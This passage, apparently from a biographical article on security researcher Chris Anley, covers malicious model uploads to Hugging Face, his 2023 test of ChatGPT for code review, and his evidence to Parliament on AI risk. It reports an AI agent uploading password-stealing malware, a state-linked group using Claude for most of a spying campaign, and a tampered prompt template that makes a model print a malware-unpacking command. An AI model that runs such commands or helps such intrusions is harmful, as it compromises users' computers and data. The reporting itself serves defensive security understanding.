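Attackers have since used public model collections much as Anley warned, and mostly by simple means. For *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) ran 145,000 models uploaded to three public collections between late March and early May 2026 and watched what each one did to the computer. They found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, the largest collection, which is about one in 2,600. Only two were real-world malware, and the rest were presumably tests or demonstrations. One of the two gave its maker a remote command prompt, as in NCC Group's experiments, and had 108 downloads in the three days before Ali and Case found it.

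Four existing scanners detected between 29 and 93 per cent of the 41 models. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, detected 56 per cent. The comparison favours Ali and Case's tool, since they counted only models that it had caught, but it shows that the scanning Anley recommended misses a lot.

A better solution is a file format that cannot contain code. Hugging Face introduced one, Safetensors, in 2022. It stores only a model's numbers and a short description of them. The project moved to the PyTorch Foundation, an industry body, in April 2026 (Hugging Face, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026). It is unclear how widely the format is used. A supporter quoted in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* called it a de facto standard for openly available models, but *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine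 Learning Model Hosting* (2026) puts its share at 6.6 per cent of models. Both could be right if most large, popular models use it and most small ones do not.

Pickle is still widely used. According to research cited in *PickleFuzzer* (2026), monthly downloads from Hugging Face repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. *DITTO* (2026) covers recently created, popular repositories and counts 8,859 pickle files with scan results from Hugging Face. The site labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 21 "unsafe" and 2,998 "caution".

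A safer format does not stop every attack either. GGUF, a common format for running language models on a personal computer, also stores numbers rather than programs. In November 2026, Düzgün (2026) reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face had found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows remote-control program at the end of the model file, where it did nothing by itself. The attacker later changed the template that prepares each prompt so that the model would print a command for unpacking the program. A person, or an AI agent with access to the computer, still had to run the command, so the download count is not the number of infected machines. Dobler (2026) reported in *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle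 mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* that Hugging Face had blocked the five models.

Other attackers put the code in a separate file next to the model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case from the same month, in which an AI agent uploaded a program for stealing passwords and keys, disguised as a language model. The program ran if the user had turned on a setting that allows code supplied with a model to run. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and the security company that found them knew of no real victims.

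Developers often switch that setting on. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code on GitHub for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged as dangerous, though not necessarily malicious. They found 3,757 of the models, or 22 per cent, in 5,040 projects. Some of these uses were harmless, and the model that appeared most often was one that Hugging Face provides for testing. But when the researchers analysed how 817 of the projects used the models, they found no recurring pattern of checking where a model had come from.

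## Testing ChatGPT and advising Parliament on AI

Anley's 2022 paper was about attacking machine learning models, and early the next year he tried using one for part of his job. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022, runs on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. An LLM divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly calculates a likely next token from the ones before it. The training text includes a lot of code and many discussions of its flaws, so an LLM can produce text that reads like a security code review.

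In *Security Code Review With ChatGPT*, published on 9 February 2023, Anley tested how well ChatGPT could review code for security. His summary begins "Don't use ChatGPT for security code review."

### Three versions of one page

Anley took his test material from Damn Vulnerable Web Application, a training website written in PHP. It contains each type of flaw in several versions, from one that is easy to exploit to one labelled "impossible", which is meant to be safe. He chose a page that asks for an internet address and pastes it into an operating system command that runs `ping`, a program that checks whether the computer at that address responds. An attacker can type an address, a semicolon and a second command, and the server runs both commands. This is command injection, which works like SQL injection except that the attacker's text reaches the operating system instead of the database.

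Anley pasted in the easiest version and asked ChatGPT to describe the vulnerabilities. ChatGPT identified the flaw, including where the visitor's text came in and which function ran it, but listed it twice under different names. It also reported cross-site request forgery, in which another website tricks a visitor's browser into sending a request. Anley called this a false positive because another file in the application might have prevented the attack. This was a little harsh, since his reason shows only that the claim was unproven. The "impossible" version defends against this attack in the same file, and the easiest version lacks those lines, so it probably was vulnerable.

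The medium version deletes semicolons and double ampersands from the visitor's text, but an attacker can still join two commands in other ways. ChatGPT's answer correctly described the filter as inadequate, and Anley thought the review useful despite a few quibbles. He skipped the "high" version.

The "impossible" version splits the address at the dots, checks that it has four parts and that each is a number, and rejects anything else. ChatGPT again listed four problems, and this time Anley judged all four to be false positives. One was command injection, which ChatGPT attributed to missing input checks, although the code Anley had pasted in included those checks.

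### One added line

Anley then reduced the problem to a few lines:

```
$t1 = $target;
$t1 = 'x';
$cmd = shell_exec('ping ' . $t1);
```

Here `$target` stands for the visitor's text. Without the middle line, the program runs `ping` on whatever the visitor typed, and ChatGPT correctly reported command injection in that version. The middle line removes the flaw by replacing the visitor's text with the letter x, so the command is always `ping x`. ChatGPT gave almost the same answer for this version, still warning that an attacker could delete every file on the server.

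Anley explained that ChatGPT produced the kind of text that usually follows similar code, such as a warning about command injection after `shell_exec`, and did not review the code at all. He added that it would write equally well about lemon meringue pie because it had been trained on plenty of recipes.

The experiment was small, and Anley said that nobody should take it too seriously. He reported one answer to each prompt, although an LLM can answer the same question differently each time. The wording of the prompts probably mattered too. In the longer tests he asked for "the security vulnerabilities" in the code, which presupposes that there are some. When he asked ChatGPT to compare the easy version with the "impossible" one, it correctly described the input checks that it had earlier said were missing. However, his prompt for the short test asked only for "any" vulnerabilities, and ChatGPT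 still made the mistake.

He also asked ChatGPT to fix the easy version. The new code stopped command injection, which impressed him, but it used an outdated PHP filter and, in his view, left a second flaw in place.

### Why he advised against it

One of Anley's objections was that ChatGPT could handle only 4,096 tokens for the question and answer combined, or at most a few hundred lines of code. Although his article argued against trusting ChatGPT, he took this figure from ChatGPT itself. It matched the limit OpenAI published for its models at the time.

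He also pointed out that he had chosen an easy test. Command injection is among the best-known flaws, and the functions involved have recognizable names, so older scanning tools that follow fixed rules find it reliably. Other flaws depend on how a particular application is supposed to work. To check whether one customer can open another's invoice, for example, a reviewer has to understand what counts as a customer and an invoice in that application, and the relevant code may be spread over many files.

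ChatGPT's false positives were a problem because a reviewer has to disprove each one, and they were as well written as its correct answers. Using ChatGPT also meant sending the code to another company. Source code can contain secrets, and licences often restrict who may see it.

NCC Group sells security code review, so it had a commercial interest in this conclusion. Its customers also show their code to a third party, although under a contract. In an interview NCC Group published after the experiment, Anley warned about passing source code to third parties without careful controls, then advised companies to have outside professionals review their systems with access to the source code. But he had published his prompts and ChatGPT's answers, so readers could check his judgements.

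### What has changed since

Anley was judging the ChatGPT of early 2023, and his verdict is now badly out of date as a description of what LLMs can do. He expected some of this change, predicting in the same interview that input limits would grow and that some security audit work would be automated.

The clearest example involves PHP, the language of Anley's test code. On 21 October 2026 PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026) that security researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models. Anley's test was a short exercise with a known answer, whereas these were unknown flaws in PHP itself, which an estimated 70 per cent of websites use and which people had been examining for three decades. The case does not show whether false positives remain a problem, because a successful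 audit can also produce many wrong reports that researchers have to discard.

Anley's colleagues reached a similar view in April 2026, after Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos. In NCC Group's *Mythos* (2026), a summary of a customer briefing, Andy Davis, the global research director, called the model "a genuine step change" in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities with AI, but he thought people still had to check whether the reported vulnerabilities were real and how much damage they could do. David Brauchler, a technical director, said the results depended on the software around the model as well as the model itself.

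That surrounding software accounts for much of the difference from 2023. The version of ChatGPT that Anley tested could only read the code and reply. A newer system can also run the program and try the attack, so it can discard some false positives before a person sees them. Anley and his colleagues had asked human researchers for much the same proof in The Shellcoder's Handbook.

The objection about disclosure still applies to models that run on another company's servers. A firm can avoid it by running a downloadable model on its own computers, although the best models cannot be downloaded.

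By February 2026 Anley's view had shifted somewhat. In a comment published in NCC Group's *International AI Safety Report* (2026), he wrote that improvements in automated vulnerability research help both attackers and defenders. He did not return to his advice about code review. He still expected AI to have a small effect and thought it could "slightly accelerate and slightly improve everything", two months before Davis spoke of a step change.

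### Evidence to the House of Lords

In July 2023 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee began an inquiry into LLMs. NCC Group sent a written submission, and Anley presented its main points in a notice from NCC Group (2023). The company wanted stronger regulators, clearer technical standards, and checks on LLMs throughout their life cycle. Where the risk justified it, these checks would include compulsory third-party testing, which NCC Group would be well placed to sell.

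Anley and three other witnesses appeared before the Communications and Digital Committee on 19 September 2023. A member asked him for the most immediate risks of LLMs (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He said that NCC Group was seeing "little to no direct evidence" of AI in the attacks its customers asked it to deal with, but that its wider research had found anecdotal evidence of criminals using AI for fraud, through fake emails, fake websites and cloned voices. He said LLMs made attackers slightly more efficient and perhaps allowed them to do some small things they could not do before.

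Overall, he put the increase in cyber security risk at "small to moderate". He thought even that was worth watching, because ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, had already made the risks much greater. The estimate is more credible because it came from a security company, which would have more to gain from alarming the committee.

Anley gave no opinion on existential risk, the risk that AI could cause human extinction. NCC Group listed the subject among the committee's interests in its notice of his appearance, but the chair asked only two other witnesses about it. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the LLM company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from LLMs. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought LLMs were not on the direct path to superintelligent systems but were "a piece of the puzzle".

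Another member asked Anley about horizon scanning, NCC Group's monitoring of new kinds of attack. He answered briefly, then turned to two weaknesses he had studied for his 2022 paper: leaks of training data and inputs that trick a model into a wrong answer. Such tricks are especially serious when a model makes a security decision, such as whether a face belongs to someone allowed to enter. He therefore wanted outside validation, openness about how companies carry out these processes, and some benchmarking of models' safety and security.

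He and Russell differed on regulation. Russell wanted a new national regulator, and wanted developers to recall any system that crossed certain lines, such as copying itself or breaking into another computer. Anley's first recommendation was to carry out the government's White Paper, which left AI to each industry's regulators with some central coordination. Russell worried that governments lacked expertise, while Anley accepted that there was a skills gap but thought the regulators and security agencies were already well aware of the issues.

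Anley then asked what should happen if this proved insufficient for the longer-term risks. He said governments might have to treat AI as an offensive capability rather than a product, and control it the way treaties and export controls already cover more dangerous technologies. In the transcript, he says the question is "at what point we should shift". In NCC Group's notice, he asks "whether" to do so, which is more tentative. He did not suggest a threshold for the shift.

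When Anthropic announced its Mythos model, it also set up Project Glasswing, a programme to pilot the model's capabilities for defence. This is only a partial answer to Anley, who was talking about controls that governments would agree on, not a developer's decision about its own product.

### What the committee adopted

The House of Lords committee's report, *Large language models and generative AI*, came out on 2 February 2024. It cites Anley for the view that LLMs made attackers more efficient and lowered the barriers to entry, without "game-changing capability leaps", and for his evidence on phishing, fraudulent websites and voice cloning. The committee concluded, much as Anley had told it, that the most immediate security concerns came from "making existing malicious activities easier".

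The committee expected the immediate security risks to have minor to moderate effects. It used the scale in the government's National Risk Register, where a moderate event kills 41 to 200 people or costs hundreds of millions of pounds. Anley's estimate sounded similar, but he had not defined his terms, and he was describing an increase in risk, not the size of an event.

NCC Group (2024) announced the report under a headline saying that the committee "adopts" its recommendations, which is partly fair. SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* notes that the report called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, which is close to the compulsory validation in NCC Group's submission. Like Anley, the committee favoured making the White Paper work over passing extensive new legislation on LLMs.

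But the headline gives the company too much credit. The committee also cited Blunsom, the disinformation specialist Lyric Jain, three regulators and two research institutes in support of its view that LLMs mainly help existing criminals. NCC Group's list of the report's recommendations includes building systems that are safe by design, which the report illustrates with a quotation from Russell. The list also includes exploring an LLM for the government's own use, which was not among the points Anley summarised from the submission. The report's chapter on risk does not address his question about offensive capabilities.

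NCC Group's announcement also says that Anley had described the attackers' gains as "moderate", leaving out the words "small to". In it, Anley called the committee's recommendations reasonable and said NCC Group strongly supported them.

### Attackers and defenders in 2026

In February 2026, Anley responded to the International AI Safety Report, a review of AI's capabilities and risks by experts from many countries. He said NCC Group was now seeing generative AI used in social engineering (attacks that deceive people), but "little evidence of the use of AI to coordinate and carry out attacks". He expected AI to be used this way at some point and thought the first sign would be an increase in attackers' speed and competence, which might be hard to detect.

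The same NCC Group page also has a more alarming statement, which describes attacks using AI as "the new normal" and recommends investing in defensive AI. It has no named speaker, and its tone differs enough from Anley's statement that it should not count as his view.

His remark was narrower than the one he had made to the Lords. In 2023 he saw hardly any AI in NCC Group's incidents. By 2026 he was seeing it in fraud, and said only that the company had not yet seen attacks run largely by AI. He expected these "at some point", but at least one had already occurred elsewhere. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude for most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. People made the main decisions, and only a few of the intrusions succeeded. One case does not show that AI-run attacks are common, but another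 followed nine months after his comment, when an AI agent uploaded a password-stealing program to Hugging Face.

In the same comment, he argued that defenders had three advantages, one being that they can more easily use the best models because attackers have to hide what they are doing. The attackers in the spying campaign did get access to a leading model, which weakens this point, but its maker noticed them and closed their accounts, which supports it.

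Anley also argued that models learn from published material, and that people share defensive information but keep the newest attack tools to themselves. The advantage this gives defenders is likely to shrink as models find new flaws by examining software directly. Much attack knowledge is also already public, some of it in Anley's own book.

Finally, he pointed out that both sides can use AI to find vulnerabilities, but defenders fix what they find, which leaves attackers fewer to use. This benefit depends on how quickly people install the fixes, as the SQL Slammer worm had shown in 2003. At the Mythos briefing, Brauchler warned that defenders would be "left in the dust" if companies could not fix flaws as fast as AI found them. After the PHP fixes, SC Media UK reported that attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but by 26 October 2026 there were no reports of mass exploitation.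 Anley said that only time would tell whether the defenders' advantages were enough.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

On 3 February 2026, the day his comment on the safety report appeared, Anley gave evidence to Parliament again, this time on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill would extend Britain's security rules for critical organisations to thousands more businesses, including data centres and companies that run other firms' computer systems. NCC Group's account of the session includes no remarks from him about AI.

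His main complaint was that the bill covered too little. Using the government's figures, he said it applied to only 0.1 per cent of private companies, or "one hundredth of the tip of the iceberg". He wanted ministers to encourage other companies to adopt voluntary schemes, including a code of practice for software suppliers that NCC Group had recently agreed to promote. NCC Group would presumably gain customers if more companies tried to meet security standards.

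A British organisation may have to report the same attack to several authorities, and the bill would add to these duties. Anley also asked for a single place to report and a single deadline, as Australia already had. He again supported separate regulators for each industry, this time because the machinery that runs factories or power stations needs different protection from office computers.

He also urged MPs to use the bill to reform the Computer Misuse Act, the British law against hacking. He said security professionals could face prosecution for legitimate defensive work, such as identifying the servers that criminals use to control ransomware. He supported a CyberUp campaign proposal for a legal defence for people who do this work and meet four conditions.
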